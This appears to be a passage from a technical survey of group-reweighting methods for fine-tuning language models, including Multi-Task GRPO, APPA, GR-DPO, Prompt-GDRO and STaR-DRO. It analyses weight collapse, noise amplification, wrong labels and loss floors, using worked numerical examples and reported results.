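A smaller step size reduces the excess weight on X but doesn't shorten the wait, because it slows the build-up and the correction equally. With a step size of 0.1, the same lead gives X a weight of 0.55, while a step size of 5 gives it more than 0.9999. In a real run the wait may be shorter, but often only because the neglected group gets much worse. If Y fell behind by 0.4 a step instead of 0.1, the weights would be equal after five steps.

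Collapse makes overcorrection last longer. At a step size of 1, a lead of 7 units gives X a weight of 0.999, and a lead of 14 gives it 0.999999. The model trains almost identically in both cases, but the larger lead takes twice as long to undo. Control engineers use the term windup for accumulated error that keeps growing after the controller's output has reached its limit.

*SPPID* (2026), which applies control theory to Lagrange multipliers, includes an anti-windup controller. It keeps the accumulating term because that term drives the violations to zero. For two groups, a simple equivalent would be capping the log-odds of the weights. A cap of 4.6 would leave each group with a weight of at least 0.01 and limit the wait in the example to 46 steps. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* instead lowers the multiplier early, once the current violation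 has fallen far enough below its running average.

Late measurements add to the problem. If the program uses losses that are ten steps old, X's lead keeps growing by 0.1 a step for ten steps after Y falls behind, from 2 to 3. Cancelling that lead takes another 30 steps, so the weights become equal 40 steps after Y falls behind instead of 20. Infrequent measurement has a similar effect. If the program measures the losses and updates the weights only every tenth training step, the 20 updates in the original example take 200 training steps.

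A group with a low weight may also be the one the program measures least often. If the program draws each batch of 32 prompts according to the weights, a group with weight 0.01 appears in about 28% of batches, and a group with weight 0.001 in about 3%.

### Collapse and recovery in Multi-Task GRPO

The clearest example of collapse in language-model training comes from Ramesh and colleagues (2026), who presented Multi-Task GRPO at ICML. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it uses a list of clues to work out which person has which property. In ARC, it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a new string. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

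The first run used strict worst-task training. Nearly all the weight moved from one worst task to the next, and almost none went to Countdown, the easiest of the three. A worst-task objective is supposed to give little weight to an easy task, but it is also supposed to raise accuracy on the worst task, and this run ended with both low worst-task accuracy and a low average.

The full method adds the improvement signal and the sampler that replaces uninformative prompts. The main baselines were GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uninformative prompts but doesn't control each task's share of the remaining prompts. Two other baselines were GRPO and DAPO with a curriculum that favours tasks with large advantages.

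The table gives results for the three-task setting, in which all the puzzles were of medium difficulty.

| Method | Task weights | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | Adaptive | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | Equal | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the new sampler only | Equal | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, $\lambda=0.25$ | Adaptive | 58.8% | At least 65.2% |

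Most of the gain over GRPO came from the sampler. It raised worst-task accuracy by 24 points with equal weights, and adaptive weights added another 4. Adaptive weights without the sampler helped the worst task but lowered the average by 8 points.

The second setting treated the easy, medium and hard versions of three puzzles as nine separate tasks. Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% on the worst task at $\lambda=1.2$, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising $\lambda$, which gives a task's reward more influence relative to its improvement, helped the worst task but lowered average accuracy. Training on the puzzle families one at a time reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model partly forgot the earlier puzzles.

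Ramesh and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics. Worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with Multi-Task GRPO at $\lambda=0.2$. At $\lambda=0.05$ it was 33.1%, with a higher average. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions from four sciences, and Multi-Task GRPO again had the highest worst-task accuracy, at 45.8%. That comparison used each method's best checkpoint for the worst task, because several baselines improved and then declined.

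### Why a low weight can be slow to recover

Multi-Task GRPO computes its weights as a softmax of adjustable numbers called logits. In strict worst-task training, the logit $\xi_k$ of task $k$ changes as follows:

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k + \eta\,w_k\,(\bar J-J_k),\qquad \bar J=\sum_j w_jJ_j,$$

where $J_k$ is the task's reward and $\bar J$ is the weighted average reward. A task with a below-average reward gains weight. The factor $w_k$ appears because the method follows the gradient of $\bar J$, and changing the logit of a task with very little weight hardly affects $\bar J$. Multiplicative weights has no such factor.

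Consider two tasks, one with a low weight and a reward 0.1 below the other's. The favoured task's logit moves slowly too, because that task has nearly all the weight and its reward is therefore close to the weighted average. With a step size of 1, and if the reward gap stays the same, the weights take this long to become equal:

| Starting weight of the worse task | Multiplicative weights | Update scaled by the task's weight |
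|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 steps | 66 steps |
| 0.01 | 46 steps | 541 steps |
| 0.001 | 69 steps | 5,064 steps |

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) studied the same update for choosing actions in games. In one test, a player tried to match an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player could also forfeit a round, which always counted as a loss. With the scaled update, the player was slow to switch to tails, and its regret grew in proportion to the length of the game, whereas with multiplicative weights its regret stayed constant.

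When the program measures only the options it samples and divides each result by that option's sampling probability to avoid bias, the factor $w_k$ cancels the division. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that updates without the factor therefore have higher variance.

This probably explains very little of Countdown's neglect, though that is an inference. The weight went to whichever task was currently worst, so Countdown was presumably ahead for most of the run, and multiplicative weights would also have given it little weight. Slow recovery would matter only if Countdown became the worst task and still failed to regain weight. Ramesh and colleagues also updated the logits with AdamW, which divides each step by the typical size of that logit's recent gradients. Once those gradients have been small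 for a while, this division largely cancels the factor $w_k$. A run with multiplicative weights on the same tasks would settle the question.

### Remedies for collapse and their costs

One way to make the objective less strict is to accept small gaps between tasks. Ramesh and colleagues start from the problem of maximizing average reward while keeping every pair of tasks within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. They turn this into a max-min problem in which the weights minimize

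$$\sum_k w_kJ_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k\left|w_k-\frac1K\right|.$$

The second term penalizes unequal weights. For a fixed model, a task keeps its equal share if its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst task's. If its lead is larger, all its weight goes to the worst task. With rewards of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Countdown would therefore keep its share only while its lead was small, and a task close to the threshold could lose or regain its whole share after a tiny change in reward. The experiments control the trade-off through $\lambda$ rather than using this formula directly.

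A squared penalty on the logits works more smoothly, pulling every logit slightly toward zero at each step. If one of two tasks stays 0.3 behind the other, plain gradient steps with a penalty strength of 0.00001 would let the lagging task's weight settle above 0.999, while a strength of 0.01 would hold it to about 0.95. The collapsed run used the weaker penalty. In the three-task setting, the stronger penalty matched the improvement signal on worst-task accuracy and gave a higher average, mainly because Countdown improved. In the nine-task setting, the same strength pushed worst-task accuracy below DAPO's. A strength of 0.0005 did better than the baselines there, but not as well as the improvement signal with a high $\lambda$.

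The improvement signal comes from asking which weights would give the best model update at each step. The answer is the set of weights that minimizes

$$\frac12\left\|\sum_k w_k\nabla J_k\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_k w_kJ_k,$$

where $\nabla J_k$ stands for the gradient of task $k$'s GRPO objective. The second part favours the worst task, and the first usually favours a mixture. If two tasks have perpendicular gradients of equal length $G$, and the first is behind by $d$, the best weight for the first is $\frac12+\lambda d/(2G^2)$. It rises steadily with the gap and reaches 1 only when $\lambda d=G^2$, whereas strict worst-task training would put it at 1 for any gap. Computing these gradients separately for every task would be expensive, so the program uses the measured change in each task's GRPO objective as an approximation.

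This remedy requires the developer to choose $\lambda$, and the value that most helped the worst task ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 across the experiments. A low value shifts effort toward tasks that improve slowly. In the nine-task setting, a low value improved performance on the hard puzzles but made performance on the easy ones worse than under DAPO.

The improvement signal also doesn't prevent weight from concentrating heavily on one task by itself. Without the new sampler, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 45% of the useful prompts, because so many of its prompts were uninformative. The loop kept raising ARC's weight, which had too little effect. In a closer comparison, Ramesh and colleagues kept the filtering and resampling but stopped enforcing each task's share. ARC's average weight rose from 0.43 to 0.63, while its share of the batch fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and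 its accuracy from 64.8% to 62.4%. Enforcing the shares thus reduced the weight that ARC needed.

The sampler requires extra generation, which made each step about 10% slower than DAPO's. Even so, at $\lambda=0.2$, Multi-Task GRPO reached 50% on the worst of the three tasks in 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO.

### Smoothed scores in APPA

*APPA*, from April 2026, limits the influence of past rewards from the start. It keeps a running average of each group's reward, equal to 80% of the old average plus 20% of the latest reward, and applies a softmax to these averages to compute the weights. If two groups' rewards had long been stable and then swapped, the order of their weights would reverse after four updates.

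The method also has a switch that turns reweighting off "to prevent over-correction". For each question it computes $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. When the average over all questions reaches 0.99, the program gives every group equal weight. This happens when the standard deviation is about 10% of the mean. For example, two groups with rewards of 0.72 and 0.88 on every question would get equal weight, whereas the softmax would give the first group about five times the second's weight. The switch can therefore end a correction early, and the weights can change abruptly when the average crosses the threshold.

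The experiments used survey questions from GlobalQA, where the groups are countries, and OpinionQA, where they are demographic groups in the United States. Three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters learned either to predict the distribution of a group's answers or to rank the possible answers. The comparison methods trained on the groups' average reward or on the lowest reward alone. The table shows the worst group's final score for one of the models, Gemma-2-2B.

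| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Average reward | Lowest reward | *APPA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, distribution | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| OpinionQA, distribution | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |

The gains on GlobalQA were consistent across all three models, but in OpinionQA's ranking test, training on the lowest reward gave the worst group a slightly higher score than *APPA* did for the other two models. All these scores measure agreement with a separate model's predictions of each group's opinions. The same predictions supplied the training rewards, so errors in them would affect both training and evaluation.

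*APPA* describes its loop as self-correcting because a group's weight falls as its average reward rises. The update that collapsed in Multi-Task GRPO also pushes weights in that direction, and a loop of this kind can still adjust them too far or too late. The experiments don't test the claim, because they report scores only at the end of training, leave out how the weights changed, and don't vary the running average, the temperature or the threshold. The final rewards on GlobalQA's distribution test were very even, but training on the lowest reward produced almost equally even ones, so this result doesn't settle the matter. A direct test would plot each group's weight beside its reward and repeat the run with a longer running average, to see whether groups then keep extra weight after they have caught up.

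## How reweighting amplifies noise

A training program can only estimate a group's true loss from a few examples. In ordinary training, the errors in these estimates mostly cancel over many steps. Reweighting amplifies them because it gives more weight to groups with higher estimated losses. An estimate can be too high because the batch happened to contain unusually high-loss examples, because the program scaled up one example from a small group, or because a label is wrong. Larger batches help with the first two problems but not with wrong labels.

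### The unluckiest group looks worst

Suppose a model serves five groups equally well, and the program measures each group's loss with a standard error of 0.1. This takes 64 comparisons per group if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.8 across comparisons. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of the five exceeds the true loss by 0.12 on average. This bias is 0.06 with two groups, 0.19 with twenty and 0.22 with fifty. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

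All five groups should have a weight of 0.2. With a typical set of errors, the softmax rule at a temperature of 0.1 gives the unluckiest group a weight of 0.47 and the luckiest 0.05. At temperature 1 the weights stay between 0.18 and 0.22, but the rule then responds just as weakly to real differences. Training on the worst group alone gives all the weight to the unluckiest group.

A different group will probably look worst in the next batch, so under the softmax rule each group's weight still averages 0.2 over many steps. But each model update depends mainly on one or two groups' examples, which makes it noisier. A group also gains weight when its batch contains unusually hard examples, and if the same batch supplies the gradient, the model trains hardest on those examples. GR-DPO uses the same single comparison for both the weight and the gradient. Measuring the losses on one batch and training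 on another would avoid the problem but take more computation.

The same bias affects evaluation. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy scores, so it tends to understate the model's true accuracy on its worst group. The understatement is largest when the groups' true accuracies are nearly equal, because any group can then score lowest by chance. This puts a method that evens out the groups at a slight disadvantage in comparisons with one that leaves a group far behind.

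### Rare, large updates for small groups

GR-DPO multiplies each comparison's effect by $N/N_g$ to cancel the effect of group size. This is the same factor that loosens its convergence bound. With a weight step size of 0.01 and a loss of 0.7, about what a model gets by guessing, one comparison from a group with half the data multiplies that group's weight by 1.014, while one from a group with 1% of the data multiplies its group's weight by 2. The average effect per training step is the same for both groups, because the program draws from the smaller one only a fiftieth as often.

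Noise can differ greatly between groups even when the average is the same. Suppose the 1% group shares the dataset with one other group, both have a constant loss of 0.7, and their weights start equal. Over 1,000 steps, the program draws from the small group about ten times. With ten draws, the weights end equal. With seven draws, the small group's weight is 0.11, and with thirteen it is 0.89. The number of draws falls outside this range in about a quarter of runs. In real training, a group that gains weight usually improves, which would counteract these changes in weight, but the model would be correcting differences that came only from the order of the data.

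Picking each group with equal probability, and doubling the step size to keep the same average effect, narrows the typical range to between 0.39 and 0.61. Shuffling the data and going through all of it before repeating any also helps, because every group then appears the right number of times in each pass.

The remaining remedy is a smaller weight step size. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two groups' losses and $s$ the standard deviation of its single-step measurements. Multiplicative weights needs about $1/(\eta\Delta)$ steps to move the log-odds of the weights by 1, which would take equal weights to 0.73 and 0.27. By then, noise has moved the log-odds by about

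$$s\sqrt{\eta/\Delta}.$$

With a smaller step size, the program therefore uses more measurements before it responds. In the example, $s$ is about 7. If the small group's loss were higher by 0.1, the program would need 1,000 steps to produce a response of 1, and the noise would be 2.2, more than twice the response. Reducing the noise to 0.22 for the same response would take a step size of 0.0001 and 100,000 steps.

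### Wrong labels attract weight

If an annotator clicks the wrong answer, the comparison has a high loss because the model has learned the right one. Suppose the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.95. A correctly labelled comparison has a DPO loss of 0.05, and a mislabelled one has a loss 58 times as large, at 3.0. For the 1% group, at a step size of 0.01, one mislabelled comparison multiplies the group's weight by 20.

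A few wrong labels can change which group looks worst. A group with 5% of its labels reversed has an average loss of 0.20 even at its loss floor. Another group has clean labels and a loss of 0.16, because the model gives the correct order a probability of only 0.85. The program shifts weight to the first group even though the model has little left to learn there. Smoothing the measurements doesn't prevent this, because the same wrong labels come up in every pass through the data.

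The IPO loss is even more sensitive because it squares the error. With a target margin of 50, a correctly labelled comparison that reaches the target has a loss of zero. If the label is reversed, the same margin gives a loss of 10,000, four times the loss at the start of training.

One defence is to drop a small fraction of the highest losses before averaging, but a neglected minority also has high losses. In the earlier example of eighty against twenty, dropping the highest 20% would remove every comparison from the minority. Trimming within each labelled group avoids this, but it can still remove comparisons from people who disagree with the rest of their group.

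A developer who knows the share $\varepsilon$ of reversed labels can instead use a corrected loss,

$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss with the recorded label and $\ell'$ is the loss with the opposite one. Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss with clean labels, so the group in the example would get its proper value of 0.05. The correction makes single measurements noisier, and it needs a separate error rate for each group if some annotators are more careful than others. It also assumes that every comparison has a correct label, which is doubtful for questions of taste.

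### The tiny step size in GR-IPO

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used a weight step size of 0.0000005 for GR-IPO on the five-country survey, which is less extreme than it looks because the starting loss was 2,500. In their synthetic tests, where the starting loss was 25, they used 0.01. A step size of 0.01 on the survey would have made the first comparison from China multiply that group's weight by about $e^{205}$, a number with 90 digits.

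Every survey comparison starts with the same loss, so early changes in the weights reflect only which groups the program happens to draw. If the losses stayed at that level, 1,000 single-comparison updates would typically raise or lower China's weight by about 11% by chance alone, before rescaling. A group whose loss was 10% higher than the others' would gain about 13% in weight over the same number of updates. The effect of a real difference in loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so after 16,000 steps the effect would be several times larger than the noise.

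Ramesh and colleagues credit the stability of training to their cuts in the learning rate and the weight step size together. Each cut divided the learning rate by ten but only halved the weight step size, so the group weights then moved five times as fast relative to the model as before. They don't report a run with a constant weight step size, so the separate effect of halving it is unknown.

The program made these cuts when the highest of the five group losses on the validation set stopped improving. That maximum was itself noisy, because the validation set held only 10% of the data, or about 31 comparisons for China and 71 for Japan. If it came out low by chance, later measurements could fail to improve on it, causing a cut too early.

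Still, the weights seem to have followed real differences between the groups. They rose for the two of the five groups whose comparisons the model had ordered least accurately before preference training. Reweighting also gave a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO, averaged over five random seeds.

### Smoothing, limits and margins in Prompt-GDRO

Prompt-GDRO, which Panaganti and colleagues at Tencent published in January 2026, has several protections against noise. It uses a running average of each group's loss, with 12% of the weight on the newest measurement. If the measurement errors are independent, smoothing has these effects:

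| Weight on the newest measurement ($\rho$) | Noise remaining | Average age of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42% | 2 steps |
| 0.12 | 25% | 7 steps |
| 0.03 | 12% | 32 steps |

The program clips each group's smoothed loss to a fixed range, multiplies it by 0.65 and exponentiates it. The result, capped at 15, multiplies the advantages of the group's answers. The cap applies only when the smoothed loss exceeds about 4.2. The factor of 0.65 probably does more than the smoothing to keep the weights steady. With a standard error of 0.1 in the raw loss, the factor alone would limit the noise in the log-weights to 0.065. It also limits the response to real differences, since a group whose smoothed loss is higher by 1 gets only 1.9 times the weight.

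Uniform mixing is meant to keep any group from being neglected. The program takes 99% of each group's probability from the softmax and 1% from an equal split, so no group's probability can fall below 0.001 when there are ten groups. But as Panaganti and colleagues describe the method, the training multipliers come from the scores before mixing, so a neglected group can still get a low training weight.

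The settings also include dividing each group's loss by the group's share of the batch. This is harmless if it turns a total loss into an average. If the loss is already an average, the division would make rare groups' measured losses very large, much as the factor $N/N_g$ does in GR-DPO. The method's description allows dividing an average this way, with a lower limit on the share, and presents it as a way to help rare groups compete.

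Prompt-GDRO has another source of noise because its groups depend on measurements. It sorts problems into ten groups by how often the model has recently solved them in at least one of several attempts. A problem near a boundary could change groups after almost every attempt, so Prompt-GDRO moves it only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin. With a boundary at 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, for example, a problem would move up at 0.55 and back down only at 0.45.

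This margin can't remove much of the noise when the program has seen each problem only a few times. The training set had about 14,100 problems. If each batch contained 256 of them, the average problem had come up about eight times by step 430, one of the checkpoints shown for the largest model. After eight attempts at a problem with a true success rate of 0.5, the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.18, almost the width of two groups. The lowest group will therefore include some problems that the model can often solve but has been unlucky on. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be noisy early in training and may bias the weights, and suggest accounting for the uncertainty when assigning groups.

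The main evidence that a steadier rule helps is Panaganti and colleagues' test on the MATH problems, where Prompt-GDRO beat the class-based version of group DRO by 1.9 points on worst-group accuracy. They attribute the difference to Prompt-GDRO spreading the weight over about 24 groups instead of "chasing a few high-variance bins". This test can't have used the main runs' difficulty groups, because there were only ten of them.

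The extra 1.9 points are weak evidence for smoothing in particular. The comparison doesn't isolate smoothing from the method's other features, and it gives a single figure for each method. If the worst group had 200 test problems, the standard error of its accuracy would be 3.4 points. The improvement over ordinary training is three times as large as the extra 1.9 points and so more convincing, but most of it also came with the narrower, less stable weights.

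### Sparse and bounded weights in STaR-DRO

*STaR-DRO*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Yale, tests similar protections in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce correct answers. The models read messages between patients and clinicians, labelled phrases with one of nine codes and a more specific sub-code, and quoted the supporting text. Noise was likely to be severe because the training set had only 1,268 sentences, each processor handled three at a time, and the rarest code had 26 annotations compared with 930 for the most common. Most batches therefore contained no examples from several groups.

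The method first smooths each group's loss, with the smoothing parameter $\rho$ falling from 0.3 to 0.03 during training. A group missing from the batch keeps its previous smoothed loss. The method then divides each smoothed loss by the average for the groups in the batch, so that large losses from early training don't dominate.

*STaR-DRO* also updates weights differently from multiplicative weights, which never reduces a weight to exactly zero. It raises each weight to a small power, adds a multiple of the group's relative loss, and subtracts a common threshold. Any group below the threshold gets a weight of zero, and the remaining values are converted back to the original scale. This concentrates the extra training on a few groups.

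To keep the easier groups from losing all their influence, the program converts the weights into bounded multipliers. For $G$ groups,

$$m_g=1+(U-1)\left(\max\left\{0,\frac{Gw_g-1}{G-1}\right\}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Groups with an equal share of the weight or less get a multiplier of 1, and a group with all the weight gets $U$. With nine groups, $U=15$ and $\gamma=0.75$, a group weight of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 3.5. The loss formula divides by the sum of the multipliers, so emphasizing hard groups reduces the influence of easy ones, although the paper describes the method as not suppressing them. In a batch of three examples with multipliers of 3.5, 1 and 1, each easy example's share falls from 33% to 18%. The multipliers limit this suppression because no example can count more than $U$ times as much as another.

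The table compares scores for four Llama models. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds, and its maximum is 100.

| Model size | Code F1: ordinary, group DRO, *STaR-DRO* | Sub-code F1: ordinary, group DRO, *STaR-DRO* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9, 75.9, 77.8 | 63.2, 61.9, 64.5 |
| 3 billion | 78.9, 76.7, 80.0 | 64.9, 63.6, 66.0 |
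| 8 billion | 78.6, 76.9, 79.8 | 66.5, 64.3, 66.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2, 80.0, 81.5 | 67.8, 68.7, 69.3 |

Standard group DRO lowered both scores for the three smaller models and raised them for the largest. *STaR-DRO* scored higher than standard group DRO in every case, and higher than ordinary fine-tuning in every case except the smallest model's code score. According to the paper, standard group DRO did poorly partly because its updates were noisy, which should harm small models more.

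Tests on the 3-billion-parameter model complicate this explanation. Standard group DRO improved the quantity it was working on, lowering the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301, even though its code score fell by 2.1 points. The full *STaR-DRO* method lowered the loss to 0.293 and raised the code score by 1.1 points. The score rose by only 0.1 points without smoothing and fell by 0.6 without the bounded multipliers. The results table gives one figure per variant and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

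The weight update may also give common groups more weight. It always adds to the weight of a group in the current batch, while an absent group gets no addition and its weight falls when the program subtracts the threshold. If only one group is in the batch, its relative loss is 1, however high or low its actual loss. With three sentences per batch, the weights must partly reflect how often each group appears. Loss fell by 14% for frequent groups and 9% for rare ones, which fits this explanation. But the frequent groups also started with higher losses, so difficulty could also explain the difference.

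*STaR-DRO* proposes preference training only as an extension and didn't test it. Its sparse weights and bounded multipliers might limit the effect of sampling noise there, but the method doesn't distinguish hard groups from groups with unreliable labels. If people disagree about the preference labels in a group, the group's smoothed loss could stay high and keep its multiplier raised indefinitely.

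### The price of smoothing

Smoothing helps most when the weights depend only on the smoothed losses, as in Prompt-GDRO. It helps less when the rule accumulates losses. A measurement that contributes 12% of its value to the running average at one step still contributes 10.6% at the next and 9.3% at the one after, and these contributions eventually add up to 100%. The accumulated total therefore ends up with nearly the same noise as it would without smoothing, only later, so smoothing mainly prevents sudden jumps in the weights.

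This makes the large effect of smoothing in *STaR-DRO* surprising, because that method accumulates its smoothed losses. Sudden jumps may be especially harmful in small batches, or the effect may be partly due to chance.

The delay can also turn a stable loop into an unstable one. In the earlier example with curved losses, where two groups' losses are lowest at different values of one parameter, alternating updates with a model step of 0.1 and a weight step of 0.6 made the swings shrink by 11% a step. Smoothing the losses with $\rho=0.12$ before accumulating them makes the swings grow by 4% a step instead, and lowers the largest stable weight step from 9 to 0.21. A softmax of the smoothed losses avoids this problem. With the same model step and smoothing, its swings shrink by about 16% a step at any temperature from 0.02 to 10.

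With simultaneous updates and a slow-moving model, the limit on the weight step shrinks in proportion to $\rho$. In the same example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.06 at $\rho=0.12$. A developer who smooths more heavily to reduce noise may therefore also have to reduce the step size, which delays the response further. *STaR-DRO* warns in its appendix that a large step with light smoothing is most likely to make the weights swing because of noise. In its tests, too large a step concentrated the weight on a single group, while too small a step left the weights almost equal.

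The delay affects rare groups most. If a group appears in one batch out of twenty and its estimate stays fixed in between, then at $\rho=0.03$ it takes about 460 steps to replace half of the old estimate. The single-processor runs in *STaR-DRO* had at most about 850 steps with reweighting on. For much of that time, the group's weight would depend on how the model performed hundreds of steps earlier.

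Measuring more examples at each step reduces noise without adding delay. To match the effect of smoothing at $\rho=0.12$, the program would need about 16 times as many examples, or 1,000 comparisons per group instead of 64. These measurements don't require gradients, so each takes less compute than a training example, and the program could make them less often. But many groups don't have 1,000 comparisons. With 25 comparisons and the same standard deviation of 0.8, a group's average loss has a standard error of 0.16 as an estimate of the average loss for the people the group represents, and measuring the same 25 again doesn't reduce that error.

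## Groups that stay worst-off under any weighting

Some groups keep the highest loss even when the weights are stable and the measurements are accurate. Their labels may be partly random, or the model may have to give the same answer to them and to a group that wants the opposite. They may have too few comparisons, or the model may already fit their training data almost perfectly. Extra weight does little in any of these cases, and each needs a different remedy, so a developer needs tests to distinguish them.

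### Disagreement within a group

Suppose that 60% of the annotators in one group prefer the same answer in every comparison. The best possible model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, and its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.673.$$

The divided group's loss floor is only slightly below 0.693, the loss a model gets by guessing. In a more united group, where 95% prefer the same answer, the floor is 0.199.

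Once a model has reached the loss floor for both groups, it can't improve on either. But multiplicative weights keeps shifting weight toward the group with the higher loss, because the two losses still differ by 0.474. With a step size of 0.01, the ratio of that group's weight to the other's reaches about 115 to 1 after 1,000 steps.

The united group then has less than 1% of the weight, which leaves it almost unprotected. Its loss could rise from 0.199 to 0.673 without changing the worst-group loss. At that point, the model would assign a probability of only 0.51 to the answer that 95% of the group prefer.

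Something similar may happen when a method compares rewards. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) state in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the group with the lowest reward under a max-min objective is the one whose ideal model has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out answers. This can't hold for all rewards, because lowering all of a group's rewards by a constant can make that group the lowest without changing its ideal model.

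A developer can estimate a group's floor by showing each comparison to two of the group's annotators. If they disagree a fraction $d$ of the time, the floor is at least $2d\ln 2$, and it is highest if every comparison is equally contested. In the divided group, two annotators disagree 48% of the time, which puts the floor between 0.665 and 0.673. In the united group, they disagree 9.5% of the time, which puts it between 0.132 and 0.199. If the model's loss on new comparisons from a group is already in that group's range, giving the group more weight won't lower the loss much.

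A high floor can also come from a split between two consistent camps. If each person always sides with the 60% or always with the 40%, telling the model which camp the user belongs to would remove most of the floor.

### One answer for opposed preferences

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and two groups want different ones. Let $x$ be the probability that the model gives the answer group 1 wants, so group 1 gains $x$ and group 2 gains $1-x$. The gains add up to 1, so no weighting can raise both above one half. If the weights are unequal, the weighted sum is highest when $x$ is 0 or 1, depending on which group has more weight. If they are equal, the sum is the same for every $x$.

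Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use the same example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to show the value of knowing which group a user belongs to. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can give each its preferred answer, and both gain 1.

Many conflicts are milder than this. In the film-review test of MaxMin-RLHF, the majority was indifferent to length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three pairs of simulated groups, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. MaxMin-RLHF won between 54.5% and 60.0% of the time, depending on the group. For all six groups, it did better than training with a single reward model on an even mix of both groups' data. If the preferences in a pair had been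 strictly opposed, both groups could not have gained. The test used only 50 prompts, though, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### The impossibility theorem for a single reward

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that one reward model can't represent a distinctive group perfectly. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the reward fitted to everyone's choices, $\phi_u$ the parameters that fit group $u$ alone, and $\eta$ the group's share of the data. Then

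$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D},$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features from which the reward is computed. The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. It compares the group's choice probabilities with those of one other group, and it is positive if they are farther apart than that other group is from any of the rest.

The theorem expresses this mismatch as an alignment gap, the penalized reward that the group loses under the shared model compared with a model trained for it alone. The lower bound on the gap is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)/\beta^2$, so a weaker KL penalty raises it. The proof sketch gives the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta)$ instead, so the bound still exists, but its size differs.

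The proof assumes unlimited data, Bradley–Terry choices within each group, and a reward that is linear in fixed, bounded features. It also assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly. This last assumption is usually false with three or more answers, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model.

A small example shows how loose the bound is. Suppose the majority chooses A over B 95% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, and the reward has one feature, equal to 1 for A and −1 for B. If the minority has 20% of the data, the bound on its mismatch is 0.18, while the true mismatch is 2.08. Weighting the two groups equally reduces the bound to 0.11 and the true mismatch to 1.47.

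The theorem still allows reweighting to help, as the example suggests. In a weighted loss, $\eta$ is the group's weight, and raising it lowers the bound, which reaches zero when the group has all the weight. The alignment gap also compares a model with one trained for that group alone. Almost any shared model falls short of that demanding standard, including the language model from MaxMin-RLHF.

A developer can test for conflict between groups by adding the group's name to each prompt and retraining. If the groups' losses on new comparisons fall sharply, they were high because the model had to give every group the same answer. If members of a group disagree among themselves, adding the group's name won't remove the loss floor.

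### What the weights can do when prompts name the group

Adding the group's name makes the weights less important in theory. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) prove this in Lemma 4 of the GR-DPO paper, which covers a model that can learn any distribution of answers for any prompt. Let $V_g(\pi)$ be group $g$'s expected reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_g$ be the group's ideal model, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Then

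$$V_g(\pi)=\text{constant}_g-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g)\big].$$

The constant doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero when the model matches $\pi_g$. Because the prompts differ between groups, one model can match every group's ideal at once. That model gives every group its highest possible value, so it maximizes the lowest value and is also the solution to ordinary training.

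In practice the weights can still matter because the groups share the model's parameters, the data are finite and training stops early. The five-country experiments named the country in each prompt, so their gains from reweighting must have come from one or more of these causes.

The worst-case objective has other solutions in this ideal setting. Once the worst-off group has reached its maximum, another group can fall short of its own, as long as it doesn't become the worst-off. Ordinary training rules this out if all the weights are positive, because any shortfall lowers the weighted sum.

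### Too few comparisons

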